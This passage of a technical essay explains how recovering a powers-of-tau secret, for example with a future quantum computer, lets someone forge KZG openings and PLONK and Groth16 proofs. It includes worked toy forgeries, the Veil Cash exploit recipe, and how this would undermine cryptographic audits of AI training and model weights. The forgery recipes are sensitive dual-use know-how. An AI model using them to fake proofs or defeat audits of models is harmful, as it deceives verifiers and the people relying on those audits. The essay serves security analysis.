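| Roetteler and colleagues, 2017 | 2,330 | about 126 billion |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026, fewer qubits | at most 1,200 | at most 90 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026, fewer gates | at most 1,450 | at most 70 million |
| Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | 1,457 | 39 million |
| Guang and colleagues, November 2026 | about 1,245 | 21 to 23 million |

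The number of gates has fallen by a factor of more than 5,000 since 2017, while the number of qubits has roughly halved. The last row comes from a recent preprint and depends on a heuristic model of how often the approximate additions make a run fail. Under that model, the attacker should plan for about four runs.

### Curves that support pairings

None of these designs targets a curve used in powers-of-tau setups. Those setups need a curve with an efficient pairing, which Bitcoin's curve lacks, so most use BN254 or BLS12-381. Babbush and colleagues say they made no rigorous estimates for such curves, but they expect the resource requirements to be "only moderately higher" on BN254 (which they call alt_bn128). On BLS12-381, coordinates have 381 bits instead of 256, so some registers would be about 50% larger, and the attack might need a somewhat larger machine. They still expect the first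 machines that can break Bitcoin's curve to be able to break BLS12-381.

No one seems to have published an estimate specifically for a pairing-friendly curve yet. The closest work is Schrottenloher's, which gives gate counts for a version of his circuit that works modulo any prime. That generality matters for BN254 because its prime lacks the special form of the one used by Bitcoin's curve, which is very close to 2^256 and so makes remainders unusually easy to compute.

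The formulas of Roetteler and colleagues allow a rough check for BLS12-381. Going from 256 to 381 bits multiplies their qubit count by 1.5 and their gate count by 3.4. The gate figure is too high here because the formula is for curves whose group grows along with the coordinates. The group on BLS12-381 still has only about 2^255 elements, so the number of additions stays the same and the gate count grows by a factor closer to 2.3. If Google's 70-million-gate design scaled the same way, the 18 minutes would become about 40.

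That is an extrapolation from nine-year-old circuits, and a circuit designed for BLS12-381 could easily give a different factor. But the factor would have to be enormous to protect τ, because a computation a hundred times longer than Google's estimate would still finish in two days.

### How far existing machines are from this

In December 2024, Google reported using 101 of the 105 qubits on its Willow processor to store one logical qubit, which had an error about once every 700 rounds of correction. In November 2025, the hardware company Quantinuum reported 48 logical qubits on its trapped-ion machine Helios.

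The required error rate is harder to meet than the required number of qubits. Guang and colleagues say the chance of an error, per logical qubit and per Toffoli gate, must be well below one divided by the number of qubits times the number of gates. With 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates, that means well below one in a hundred billion.

Even curves as small as the toy example would require many qubits on an error-corrected machine. *Brace for impact* (2025) estimates that a 6-bit curve, only slightly larger than the group of 17 elements, would take 83 logical and 16,439 physical qubits under one set of assumptions. The Block reports that in June 2026 an advisory board set up by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase stressed that no existing quantum computer can break blockchain cryptography. However, the mathematics of the attack is not in dispute, and estimates of the size of the machine required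 keep falling.

### Why a slow machine is enough

Babbush and colleagues classify quantum attacks by how much time the attacker has and whether she can reuse the result. In an *on-spend attack*, she must find the key behind a payment before the network records the payment, which takes about ten minutes on average for Bitcoin. In an *at-rest attack*, she can spend days or more on a key that has been public for a long time. In an *on-setup attack*, such as recovering τ, she targets a protocol's fixed public parameters and can reuse the result on ordinary computers.

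An attacker must run a new quantum computation for each key, though processing several together saves some work. The researchers estimate that breaking the thousand richest Ethereum accounts would take a fast machine almost nine days, and each key would open only one account. A single computation of τ, however, affects every proof checked against that string, including proofs about future training runs.

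The attacker also has no deadline. The Sapling parameters have been public since 2018, and anybody can download them. Google's best-known figure, nine minutes, applies to a machine that has done half of the work in advance and is waiting for a Bitcoin user to reveal a key. That head start is irrelevant to an attacker who has had both G and τG for years. She can use designs that would be far too slow to intercept a payment:

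| Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | fewer than 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Neutral atoms, faster design | 26,000 | about 10 days |
| Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days |
| Neutral atoms, smaller design | about 10,000 | about 264 days |

The trapped-ion figures come from IonQ's *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures*. IonQ sells trapped-ion computers and employs Häner and his colleagues, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The neutral-atom figures come from Quantum Computing Report and describe designs by the company Oratomic. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the designs make different assumptions about hardware. The neutral-atom designs, for instance, save qubits with error-correcting codes that need connections between distant qubits. Google's team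 chose a layout that connects only neighbouring qubits, which needs more qubits but is better understood.

An attacker with time to spare can also make each computation shorter. Guang and colleagues split the attack into 102 runs of 11.9 million Toffoli gates, each of which reveals a little about the secret, and combine the results on an ordinary computer. The total work is almost nine times that of their baseline, which is three attempts with the design of Häner and colleagues. But the machine has to keep its qubits intact for less than a third as many gates at a stretch, so it can be slower. They also prove that much shorter runs would reveal almost nothing. Splitting the attack barely changes the size of the machine, which still needs about 1,250 logical qubits.

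The attacker ends up with a number about 32 bytes long. She can confirm that it is correct in a fraction of a second, keep it for years, or give it to someone who has never had access to a quantum computer.

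## How the secret breaks a KZG commitment

KZG commitments, which use a powers-of-tau string, are named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. In *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (2010), they showed how to prove the value of a committed polynomial at a chosen point without revealing the rest of the polynomial.

### Committing and opening

In a toy example, the string is [1], [6], [2], [12] and the polynomial is f(X) = 1 + 2X + X². The prover commits to f by combining elements of the string to get [1] + 2[6] + [2] = [15]. The verifier then asks for the value of f at z = 3, and the true answer is y = 16.

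To support that answer, the prover relies on a fact from school algebra: f(z) = y exactly when X − z divides f(X) − y without a remainder. Here

f(X) − 16 = X² + 2X − 15 = (X − 3)(X + 5).

She evaluates the quotient X + 5 at τ in hidden form, which gives [6] + 5[1] = [11], and sends this element as the opening. In general, the commitment C and the opening W are

C = [f(τ)] and W = [(f(τ) − y)/(τ − z)].

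The verifier can compute [τ − z] from the public element [τ]. In this case it is [3]. She then uses the pairing to check that the number hidden in W, multiplied by τ − z, equals the number hidden in C minus y:

e(W, [τ − z]) = e(C − [y], [1]).

She accepts because 11 × 3 = 33 and 15 − 16 = −1 both leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 17. C and W each take 48 bytes on the BLS12-381 curve, according to *Polynomial Commitment Schemes*, a chapter of online notes.

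Now suppose the prover wants to claim that f(3) = 5. The division leaves a remainder:

f(X) − 5 = (X − 3)(X + 5) + 11.

The 11 is the gap between the true value and the claimed one. To pass, an opening would have to be [τ + 5] plus 11 copies of [1/(τ − 3)]. She can compute the first part but not the second, because the string only lets her add up multiples of powers of τ. In the toy group, [1/(τ − 3)] is [6], or six copies of [1], but if she knew it was six, she could work out τ.

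The verifier never sees the polynomials. As *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* points out, the check tests the division only at X = τ. Someone who knows τ therefore only has to make the equation hold at that point, even if it fails elsewhere.

### The forged opening

The forger solves the verifier's equation for W:

W = (C − yG)/(τ − z).

To open [15] at z = 3 to the false value 5, she subtracts [5] to get [10] and divides by 3. Dividing by 3 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 6, so the result is [60] = [9]. The verifier computes 9 × 3 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10, and accepts because this equals 15 − 5.

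Apart from computing yG, which the verifier must also do, the forger needs only one subtraction and one multiplication of a point by a number. On a real curve, these two operations take a few hundred point additions. An honest prover whose polynomial has a billion coefficients must combine about a billion elements of the string, so forging a proof takes much less computation than producing an honest one.

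The opening [9] also looks exactly like an honest one. The polynomial g(X) = 9X + 12 has g(6) = 66, which is 15 modulo 17, so its commitment is also [15]. Its value at 3 is 5, so a prover who had committed to g would have sent [9] too. For any C, y and z (other than z = τ), only one W passes, so nobody can tell from the opening how it was made.

*Breaking into the vault of Loki* works through a forgery on BLS12-381, in a setup with a badly chosen τ. The polynomial's value at 1 is 1564, but the forged opening passes for the value 3. In this setup τ³² = −1, so τ³² − 1 = −2. Since τ³² − 1 also equals (τ − 1)(1 + τ + τ² + ... + τ³¹), 1/(τ − 1) is −1/2 times that sum of powers. Anyone can compute the sum in hidden form from the string, and therefore 1/(τ − 1) as well. The forger multiplies the hidden form of 1/(τ − 1) by 1561, the difference between the two values, and adds it to the honest opening.

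This attack did not use τ itself, but the forger could have found τ by trying all 64 numbers that satisfy τ⁶⁴ = 1. With a properly random τ, neither the attack nor the search is feasible for an ordinary computer.

### The assumption behind binding

Kate and colleagues distinguish two kinds of binding. *Polynomial binding* means that nobody can find two different polynomials with the same commitment. Anyone who found such a pair could subtract one polynomial from the other to get a polynomial that is zero at τ, efficiently find its roots, and test which one is τ. Polynomial binding therefore holds as long as nobody can compute τ from the string.

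*Evaluation binding* means that nobody can open one commitment to two different values at the same point. It depends on the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption, which ceremonies also rely on. This assumption says that nobody can feasibly compute a pair c and [1/(τ + c)] from the string. *Short Signatures Without Random Oracles* (Boneh and Boyen, 2004) introduced the assumption for digital signatures.

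The two openings of [15] show the connection. One is [11], for the value 16, and the other is [9], for the value 5. Subtracting one verification equation from the other gives

(11 − 9)(τ − 3) = 5 − 16.

So dividing [11] − [9] = [2] by −11 must give [1/(τ − 3)]. Modulo 17, −11 is 6, and dividing by 6 means multiplying by 3, which gives [6]. Anyone who has both openings can do this calculation without knowing τ, and the result solves the strong Diffie-Hellman problem with c = −3. If that problem is infeasible, producing the two openings is infeasible too.

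Boneh and Boyen supported their assumption with a lower bound for *generic* attackers, who treat group elements as meaningless labels and can only add, pair and compare them or apply a map between the two curve groups. For a group of size p and a string that stops at [τ^q], such an attacker needs on the order of √(p/q) operations. For the Perpetual Powers of Tau string, that is about 2^113 operations, which matches the number Cheon's classical attack needs.

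The bound does not cover Shor's algorithm, even though the algorithm also only adds points. Boneh and Boyen count operations on one definite element at a time, whereas a quantum computer adds points in superposition.

A discrete-logarithm solver who has found τ = 6 can compute such a pair with one division. With c = 1, she calculates 1/7 = 5, because 7 × 5 = 35 leaves a remainder of 1, so (1, [5]) is a solution. The proof that KZG is binding therefore no longer applies. A scheme can stay secure without its proof, but KZG does not, because she can also use τ in the formula for a forged opening.

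Kate and colleagues also describe a randomised version of the scheme, in which the prover adds a commitment to a random polynomial under a second generator. This hides the committed polynomial perfectly, even from someone with unlimited computing power. But the commitment is still binding only under the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption, and a forger who knows τ can forge an opening as before, with one more term to subtract before dividing.

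### Opening at the secret point

The forger's formula divides by τ − z, so it fails when z = τ. The verifier's element [τ − z] is then [0], so the left side of her equation vanishes and she only checks whether C = [y]. In the toy group, she accepts only the true value 15 at z = 6, whatever W is. A KZG commitment is therefore still binding at one point, even against someone who knows τ.

This doesn't help the verifier. A random point has about a 1 in 2^255 chance of being τ, and even if she knew τ and asked for the value there, she would learn f(τ), from which she could infer almost nothing about any particular weight or record. In a system that derives its points by hashing, a forger who got τ would notice and change something in a commitment to get a new point.

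The proof of binding has to handle the case z = τ separately, since 1/(τ − z) would then divide by zero. *Polynomial Commitment Schemes* first compares [z] with the public element [τ]. If they match, the attacker's z is the trapdoor, and solving the strong Diffie-Hellman problem takes only simple arithmetic.

### Commitments with no polynomial behind them

The formula for W uses C only as a point, so the forger doesn't need to know a polynomial that gives C, or even the number hidden in it. Suppose she takes [4], a point somebody made by hashing a sentence. To open it at 3 to the value 5, she computes ([4] − [5])/3 = [11]. The check passes because 11 × 3 and 4 − 5 both leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 17.

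Proof systems also need a guarantee that the committer knows a polynomial, which binding alone does not provide. *ZKTorch* (2025), which uses KZG commitments in proofs about machine-learning models, notes that cryptographers often prove the security of such systems in the *algebraic group model*. This model assumes that anyone who outputs a group element can also say how they combined it from elements they already had. For a prover who starts from the setup string, the coefficients of that combination define a polynomial. A forger who knows τ can explain C in this way, for example as four copies of [1], and still open C to values that the corresponding polynomial does not have.

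Knowing the secret would most directly undermine an audit that relies on the order of events. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes one in which the trainer of a language model commits to its weights before the auditor picks the test sequences. This order is meant to stop the trainer from fitting the model to the test. If the audit used a KZG commitment and the trainer knew τ, she could commit to an arbitrary point, wait for the test, train on it, and open the old commitment to the new weights.

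### Other people's weights and data

The forger can also open a commitment that someone else made, including one that an honest developer published years ago. C is public, she chooses z and y, and the formula uses none of the committer's secrets.

To commit to a list, Kate and colleagues use a polynomial f for which f(1) is the first entry, f(2) the second and so on. The toy polynomial has f(1) = 4, f(2) = 9 and f(3) = 16, so [15] could be a commitment to a model with the three weights 4, 9 and 16. Given the forged opening [9], a verifier would accept 5 as the third weight instead of 16.

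One element can also open several positions at once, which Kate and colleagues call batch opening, and the forger can fake this too. To open weight 1 to 7 and weight 3 to 5, she takes the line through the points (1, 7) and (3, 5), which is 8 − X and equals 2 at τ. She then computes ([15] − [2])/((6 − 1)(6 − 3)) = [13]/15 = [2]. The single element [2] supports both false weights, and one element could support a million in the same way.

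*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses commitments of this kind for language models of up to 70 billion parameters. The developer commits to the weights once, at registration, using a variant called HyperKZG over the curve BN254, and reuses that commitment for every later request. The prototype generated its own setup parameters for testing, and the paper warns that whoever generated them may know the trapdoor τ. Even if the setup parameters came from a ceremony, a quantum attacker who recovered τ could open every registered commitment to false values.

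Commitments to training data are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a developer honestly commits to a dataset that contains no pirated books. An accuser who has τ could open a run of positions to a page from a novel. The developer could respond with the true opening of the same positions, and both openings would pass verification. A court comparing them would learn that somebody had broken the scheme, but could not tell from the openings who was telling the truth.

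Even revealing the whole file would not always show which weights the developer originally committed to. The toy string has room for a fourth entry, and f(4) = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8, so the full list behind [15] is 4, 9, 16 and 8. Suppose the last entry is padding. A dishonest developer who wants the third weight to be 5 can keep 4 and 9 and solve one linear equation for the new padding, which is 3. Committing to the list 4, 9, 5, 3 gives [15] again. On a real curve, one free entry would let the developer replace all the others.

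Forging a whole file is harder for an outsider. To find the right padding, she needs the number 15, which she can't get from the point [15] and τ alone. Unless she already knows the original file, she has to run the quantum computation again for that commitment. She can open individual positions without a second run.

### What a plain hash would change

If the developer had published an ordinary hash of the file, such as SHA-256, τ would not help anyone pass off a different file as the original, because the hash has no public parameters generated from a secret. Shor's algorithm does not apply to the hash either, and finding a second file with the same 256-bit hash is still far from feasible with known quantum search methods.

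Hash commitments are less convenient to open than KZG commitments. To open a plain hash, the developer has to reveal everything she committed to. With a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, she can reveal just one entry and one hash per level. For a billion weights, that is about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, compared with 48 bytes for a KZG opening.

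Hashes also add work when a proof has to refer to the committed file. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), the prover computes the hash of the hidden weights inside the proof, so the circuit must include equations for the hash function as well as the model. *Artemis* (2024) reports that checking a proof against committed weights and inputs has become a dominant source of overhead in this field. For an image classifier called VGG, its method cuts the overhead of these checks from 11.5 times to 1.1 times. The method works with any polynomial commitment scheme whose commitments can be added together, including schemes without a trusted setup, so developers don't need KZG to keep this overhead low.

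Publishing hashes of the data and weights does not protect the proofs about them. In the system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built, these proofs can use KZG commitments internally, and someone who knows τ could open any of those commitments to false values.

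## From one false opening to a proof of any statement

A forger who can open commitments falsely still has to get a whole proof accepted. The verifier checks that the opened values satisfy an equation at a point derived by hashing the forger's commitments. In PLONK and similar systems, which use KZG commitments, false openings are enough to pass this check. Groth16 has no openings, and its trapdoor has several parts. Forging a Groth16 proof takes even less work.

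### Forging a PLONK proof

*PLONK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019) described a proof system that can use one universal string for many circuits. According to *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), its popular form combines KZG commitments with challenges that the prover gets by hashing. It is built on the test from the first section, in which the prover commits to polynomials and the verifier checks an identity between them at one random point r.

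Suppose a circuit has two rows, and each row squares a secret number modulo 17 and compares the result with a public number. The public numbers are 4 and 3, so the statement is that the prover knows a square root of each. The number 4 has the root 2, but 3 has no root, because the only squares modulo 17 are 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 and 16. An honest prover therefore has no witness from which to build a proof.

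The verifier runs a polynomial through the public numbers herself. P(X) = 5 − X gives 4 at row 1 and 3 at row 2. If a polynomial A gave the secret roots, then A² − P would be zero at both rows and would equal H·(X − 1)(X − 2) for some polynomial H. The verifier therefore asks for commitments to A and H and tests whether

A(r)² − P(r) = H(r)·(r − 1)(r − 2).

A forger who knows that τ = 6 proceeds as follows.

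1. She sends two arbitrary points, [10] and [3], as the commitments to A and H. She has no polynomials in mind.
2. She hashes the statement and the two points, as the rules require. Say the result is r = 4. Then P(4) = 1 and (4 − 1)(4 − 2) = 6.
3. She picks any value for A(4), say 5. Since 25 − 1 = 24, she has to claim that H(4) = 24/6 = 4.
4. She opens [10] to 5 with ([10] − [5])/(6 − 4) = [11], and [3] to 4 with ([3] − [4])/(6 − 4) = [8].

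The verifier recomputes the hash and gets 4. Both openings pass, because 11 × 2 and 10 − 5 both leave a remainder of 5, while 8 × 2 and 3 − 4 both leave 16. The identity also holds, so she accepts the proof that somebody knows a square root of 3.

The cheat in the first section had to know r before committing, but this forger does not. The hash still prevents her from changing her commitments after she sees r, so she changes the values she opens them to. The system relies on binding, not the hash, to ensure that each commitment can be opened to only one value at r.

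The method works for any circuit because H(r) appears only once in the identity, multiplied by a number that the verifier calculates herself. The forger can pick every other value at random and solve for H(r). This fails only if the challenge r is a row number or τ, in which case the forger changes a commitment and hashes again to get a new r. With a million rows and 2^255 possible challenges, the forger should never need to do this.

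Real PLONK circuits have more parts. For example, the output of one multiplication is often an input to another, and the verifier must check that the prover used the same number in both places. PLONK enforces these copies with an extra committed column, a running product, which the prover opens at r and at a neighbouring point. Further hashed challenges supply random weights that combine the copy rules and the arithmetic rules into a single identity. For each extra column, the forger chooses one more arbitrary curve point and one or two more arbitrary values.

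To keep proofs short, the prover merges the openings at each point, so she sends only two. The verifier then uses a last challenge to combine the two into one pairing check. The forger makes each opening valid separately, so the combined check passes for any challenge. Many versions also leave out the value H(r). Instead, the verifier builds a combined commitment from the claimed values and checks that it opens to a particular number, and the forger opens it to that number.

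The forger needs τ and the verification key, and performs about as many group operations as the verifier. It doesn't need the training data, the weights or even the long string that honest provers use.

### Groth16 and its single equation

A Groth16 proof consists of three elements, [a], [b] and [c]. The verifier checks one equation between the hidden numbers:

ab = αβ + γx + δc.

The Greek letters are secrets from the setup, and the verification key contains each of them in hidden form. (The phase 2 secret, called α in the simplified example of a ceremony, is δ here.) The number x represents the statement. The verifier computes [x] by adding up elements of the key, weighted by the public inputs, so a different fingerprint W or D would give a different x.

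The setup also gives provers a supply of elements that already include a division by δ. An honest prover builds [c] from these, and as far as anyone knows she can do so only if her values satisfy the circuit. Someone who knows the secrets does not need the supply. Groth, in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, describes a *simulator*, a program that takes the secrets and the statement but no witness. It picks a and b at random and solves the equation for c:

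c = (ab − αβ − γx)/δ.

As a toy example, let α = 2, β = 3, γ = 1, δ = 5 and x = 4. The simulator might pick a = 10 and b = 7, then compute c = (70 − 6 − 4)/5 = 12. The verifier accepts because 10 × 7 and 6 + 4 + 5 × 12 both equal 70.

A forgery is a better test of the formula when the statement the verifier sees is false. A teaching notebook by duyuefeng0708, in *Break*, uses the formula to "prove" modulo 101 that x = 5 satisfies x² = 9. The verifier never sees the 5, only the claim that somebody knows a square root of 9, which is true because 3 is one. The notebook's first exercise asks for a proof that x² = 50 has a solution modulo 101. It has none, but the same formula produces a proof that passes.

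### A forgery from one logarithm

Groth's simulator gets its secrets from the setup. A quantum attacker would have to compute them, and for this formula she would need δ, γ and either α or β. She can manage with less by copying. The elements [α] and [β] are in the verification key, so she sends them as [a] and [b] without knowing the numbers. Then ab and αβ cancel, which leaves

c = −γx/δ.

In the toy example, c = −4/5 = 6 modulo 17, because 4 + 5 × 6 = 34, a multiple of 17. Her proof is [2], [3], [6], and the verifier accepts it because 6 and 6 + 4 + 30 = 40 leave the same remainder when divided by 17.

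Now she needs only the ratio of γ to δ. In many systems, γ is public. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that snarkjs, a common tool for Groth16 setups, leaves γ at 1 and randomises only δ. The attacker then needs only the discrete logarithm of [δ]. The setup publishes [δ] in both of the pairing's groups, so she can compute the logarithm in the first, where Shor's algorithm takes less computation.

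If γ is secret, she still needs to compute only one discrete logarithm. The formula for c needs only the ratio γ/δ, which is the discrete logarithm of [γ] with respect to [δ]. She has to compute it in the second group because Groth's parameters give [γ] only there.

A suspicious verifier could notice that the proof begins with two elements of her own key. The forger can remove this trace with public elements alone, because anyone can turn one accepted Groth16 proof into another. If she adds s copies of [δ] to [b] and s copies of [a] to [c], both sides of the equation grow by saδ. If she then multiplies [a] by a number k and divides [b] by k, their product stays the same. With s = 3 and k = 5, the toy proof changes like this:

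| Step | [a] | [b] | [c] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the key | [2] | [3] | [6] |
| After adding three copies | [2] | [1] | [12] |
| After multiplying and dividing by 5 | [10] | [7] | [12] |

The last row is the proof that the simulator produced. Here s and k were chosen to give that proof, but random choices would have produced every pair (a, b) with equal probability, except those with a = 0.

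### Why the forgery looks honest

An honest Groth16 prover adds independent random multiples of δ to a and b. In the toy group, this makes all 17 × 17 = 289 pairs (a, b) equally likely, whatever the witness, and the equation allows exactly one c for each pair. The simulator chooses uniformly from the same pairs and gets the same c for each, so its proofs have exactly the same distribution as honest ones. A forger who copies and then re-randomises misses only the pairs with a = 0, which on a real curve are about one in 2^255.

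More computing power would not help anyone tell forged proofs from honest ones. Under the definition of perfect zero-knowledge that Groth uses, even someone who has the trapdoor can do no better than guess whether a proof is honest or simulated. An investigator who ran the same quantum computation as the forger would recover her secret but would not learn which proofs she had made.

PLONK provers hide their values in a similar way, by adding to their columns random multiples of Z, the polynomial that is zero at every row. The values at the rows stay the same, but the commitments and the opened values look random, like the forger's. Chaliasos and colleagues note that some applications leave the randomness out because they need only short proofs, not secrecy. In those applications, someone who had the witness could recompute the honest proof and compare it with the one on file. The inspector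 in the running example can't do this without the witness, and no witness exists for a false statement.

### The simulator and the forger

Groth's paper contains a recipe for forgery because of how cryptographers show that a proof reveals nothing about the witness, which here is the weights and data. They describe a program, called the simulator, that could have produced the same proof without the witness. A proof made without the weights and data can't reveal anything about them.

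It must have some advantage over ordinary provers, or anyone could run it and no proof would be worth anything. In Groth's definitions, the setup therefore has two outputs, the public parameters and a "simulation trapdoor". The simulator receives the trapdoor. The attacker in the definition of soundness receives only the parameters. A quantum computer moves the attacker from the second position to the first, and the definition of soundness makes no promise about an attacker in that position. (Groth proves soundness only against generic attackers and calls this an "aggressive stance" taken for the sake of efficiency.)

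Zero-knowledge only requires the simulator to work for true statements, but Groth16's simulator also works for false ones, because the formula for c works for every x. More generally, when the truth of statements is hard to determine, no design can have a simulator that reliably fails on false ones. If one existed, anybody could generate their own parameters, keep the trapdoor, and run the simulator to test quickly whether a statement is true.

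However, a simulator is not always a practical threat. Many systems without a trusted setup also have simulators, but those rely on choosing the hash function's outputs, which is allowed in a mathematical proof but impossible with a fixed function such as SHA-256. Groth16's simulator relies instead on a few secret numbers that the public parameters determine, and Shor's algorithm can compute them.

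### Three meanings of "universal"

Babbush and colleagues call the result of an on-setup attack a "universal reusable backdoor". "Universal" could mean three things here, and a backdoor can be universal in one sense but not another.

For a given circuit, the forger can produce a proof for any public inputs she chooses. She recalculates a few values in PLONK with KZG, or c in Groth16.

An attacker who recovers KZG's τ can forge proofs for every circuit that uses the string, including circuits not yet written. An attacker who went after Groth16's δ would have to run the quantum computer again for each new phase 2, because each δ is specific to one circuit.

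That suggests circuit-specific setups limit the damage, but Groth16 also relies on the shared powers of τ from phase 1. It follows from Groth's equations that τ by itself is enough to forge, without δ. Take γ = 1. The number x then has the form βu + αv + w, where u, v and w are the values at τ of polynomials that the circuit and the public inputs determine. A forger who knows τ can calculate all three. She adds u to the public [α] to get [a], and adds v to the public [β] to get [b]. The product is

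(α + u)(β + v) = αβ + αv + βu + uv,

which exceeds αβ + x by uv − w. So she needs c = (uv − w)/δ. She does not know δ, but the parameters contain the element [Z(τ)/δ], which honest provers use for the quotient H. Dividing it by Z(τ), a number she can calculate, gives her [1/δ], and that is all she needs.

In the toy group, let u = 2, v = 3 and w = 9. Then x = 6 + 6 + 9 = 21, or 4 as before. The polynomial (X − 1)(X − 2) equals 3 at τ = 6, so the public element is [3/5] = [4], and dividing it by 3 gives [7]. The forged proof has a = 2 + 2 = 4, b = 3 + 3 = 6 and a third element of −3 × [7] = [13]. The verifier accepts it because 4 × 6 = 24 and 6 + 4 + 5 × 13 = 75 both leave a remainder of 7.

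One computation of τ for the Perpetual Powers of Tau would therefore break every Groth16 circuit whose setup started from that string and every PLONK circuit that uses it. Running a fresh phase 2 for each new model protects against an attacker who has recovered an old δ, but not against one who has recovered τ.

A forger can use the recovered secret any number of times in both systems, because all the formulas above run on an ordinary computer. The word "reusable" in the researchers' phrase already covers this.

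### What the forger cannot change

The verifier chooses the verification key, and the key fixes the circuit. A forger can make the verifier accept a false statement about that circuit, but she cannot make the verifier check a different one. If the circuit describes a thousand training steps on a particular architecture, her proof is about a thousand steps on that architecture.

A proof also passes only for the public inputs it was made for. The forged PLONK proof about the numbers 4 and 3 would almost certainly fail for 4 and 5, since both P and the hashed challenge would change. The forger can make a second forgery in milliseconds, but the inspector still reads the statement herself. If the inspector holds a copy of the model and finds that its hash is not W, she will know that no proof about W describes her copy.

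Other checks that the verifier makes outside the proof also still work, such as verifying a signature from a different cryptographic system or rejecting a claim that has already been submitted. These checks give less protection when the verifier relied on the circuit to check more of the claim.

### Forgeries that needed no quantum computer

Errors in classical systems have already let people forge proofs, or could have. The most prominent was in Zcash's first proof system, for which six people held the ceremony with air-gapped computers and DVDs. According to *The infinite inflation glitch*, the cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found the flaw in March 2018 while preparing a presentation about that ceremony.

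The algorithm for generating parameters, from a 2014 paper, produced some unnecessary elements. Gabizon (2019) showed in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that these elements let anyone turn a valid proof for some public input into a proof for any public input. In that system, the verifier adds the contribution of the public inputs to an element supplied by the prover. A consistency check was supposed to stop the prover from including a public contribution of her own, but the unnecessary elements let her pass it. If the true input contributes 4 and the false one 9, she subtracts 5 from her element, the verifier adds 9 instead of 4, and the total is the same as in the valid proof.

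Even if all six participants had deleted their secrets perfectly, a forger could still have made false proofs, because the ceremony's public output contained what the forger needed. The forger did not have to know any of the setup's secrets, and in a cryptocurrency could have created unlimited counterfeit money.

Zcash replaced the system with its Sapling upgrade on 28 October 2018 (Exploit Intel, *CVE-2019-7167*) and made the flaw public in February 2019. After the upgrade, Electric Coin Company posted the transcript of the old ceremony, which it had reconstructed from the participants' DVDs. Other currencies had copied the flawed system. Fortune (2019) reports that the company gave two of them, Komodo and Horizen, 90 days' notice, but saw no responsible way to tell a third, Bitcoin Private, before the announcement.

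It is not known whether anyone used the flaw. Electric Coin Company monitored the total held in the old pool of private funds and found no sign of counterfeiting. That is decent evidence against a large theft, since withdrawing more than people had deposited would have shown up in the total. It provides little evidence about counterfeit coins that never left the pool.

PLONK has its own precedent, a vulnerability called Frozen Heart, which involves the hash instead of the setup. It is one of the 141 vulnerabilities that Chaliasos and colleagues collected, and it arose because papers had described the hashed challenges incompletely and programmers followed them. If the hash leaves out the public inputs, a forger can learn r first and then choose public inputs that make the identity hold. In the toy example, she would pick P so that P(4) took the value she needed. This gives her less freedom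 than τ would, because the calculation determines at least one public input, whereas someone with τ can choose them all.

The closest precedent to the quantum attack came around 20 February 2026, when an attacker emptied Veil Cash in one transaction, according to Rekt News' *Default Settings*. Veil Cash was a small service on the Base blockchain that let people deposit 0.1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) and later withdraw it anonymously, using a Groth16 proof that they had made a deposit.

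Its developers had skipped phase 2. When snarkjs creates a new key, it sets both γ and δ to the generator as placeholders, and the first contribution to phase 2 randomises δ. Without a contribution, γ = δ = 1, and the forged c is −x. In the toy example that is [13], and the verifier accepts because 6 + 4 + 13 = 23 leaves a remainder of 6. On a real curve, negating a point only changes the sign of its second coordinate. zkSecurity reproduced the attack with a short script that copies [α] and [β] from the key, as in the forgery above. A quantum attacker who had computed δ would run the same script with an extra multiplication by 1/δ.

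The theft also shows that a forger cannot get around rules enforced outside the proof. The service required each withdrawal to include a *nullifier*, a number it recorded so that nobody could withdraw the same deposit twice, and it paid out exactly 0.1 ETH per withdrawal. So the attacker could not claim the whole pool at once and instead forged 29 proofs with 29 invented nullifiers, for a total of 2.9 ETH.

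Days later, hackers used the same flaw to empty FoomCash, a lottery on Base and Ethereum. Rekt News wrote that it "lost $2.26 million", but the hackers were apparently rescuing the funds, so only the Veil Cash forgery appears to have been a theft. zkSecurity, whose team member led the rescue on Base, says that friendly hackers took the funds before a thief could, and values them at about $1.5 million. A separate Rekt News article, *The Unfinished Proof*, says that the $320,000 one of the hackers kept was legitimate.

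After these incidents, the security company Dedaub searched several blockchains for contracts that stored the same element twice. It found a few verifiers with γ = δ, none of which had significant funds or recent activity. An inspector can make the same comparison in seconds before she accepts a verification key. But she has no similar way to detect that somebody has computed δ, because computing it doesn't change the key.

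## What a forger could claim about AI training

### A system built on the powers of tau

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call their system ZKAudit, and it works in two stages. In the first, the developer publishes a hash of every training example, in sorted order, which fixes the dataset. A public source of random numbers then determines the order in which training uses the examples. The developer trains the model by gradient descent, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of examples, and proves for every batch that the new weights follow from the old ones. She then publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights. (The random order closes a loophole. A developer who could choose the order might use it to plant hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger.)

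In the second stage, an outsider proposes a function of the data and the weights. The developer publishes its output, with a proof that she ran it on the data and weights from the first stage. In a copyright audit, for example, the function compares features of every training item with features of a rightsholder's work. This cost $108 on a dataset of about a thousand flower photographs. Checking whether a recommender system was suppressing a particular item cost $0.42 or $10.59, depending on the precision. The most expensive audit cost $8,456, because it needed a second training run to determine how recommendations would have changed with different training inputs.

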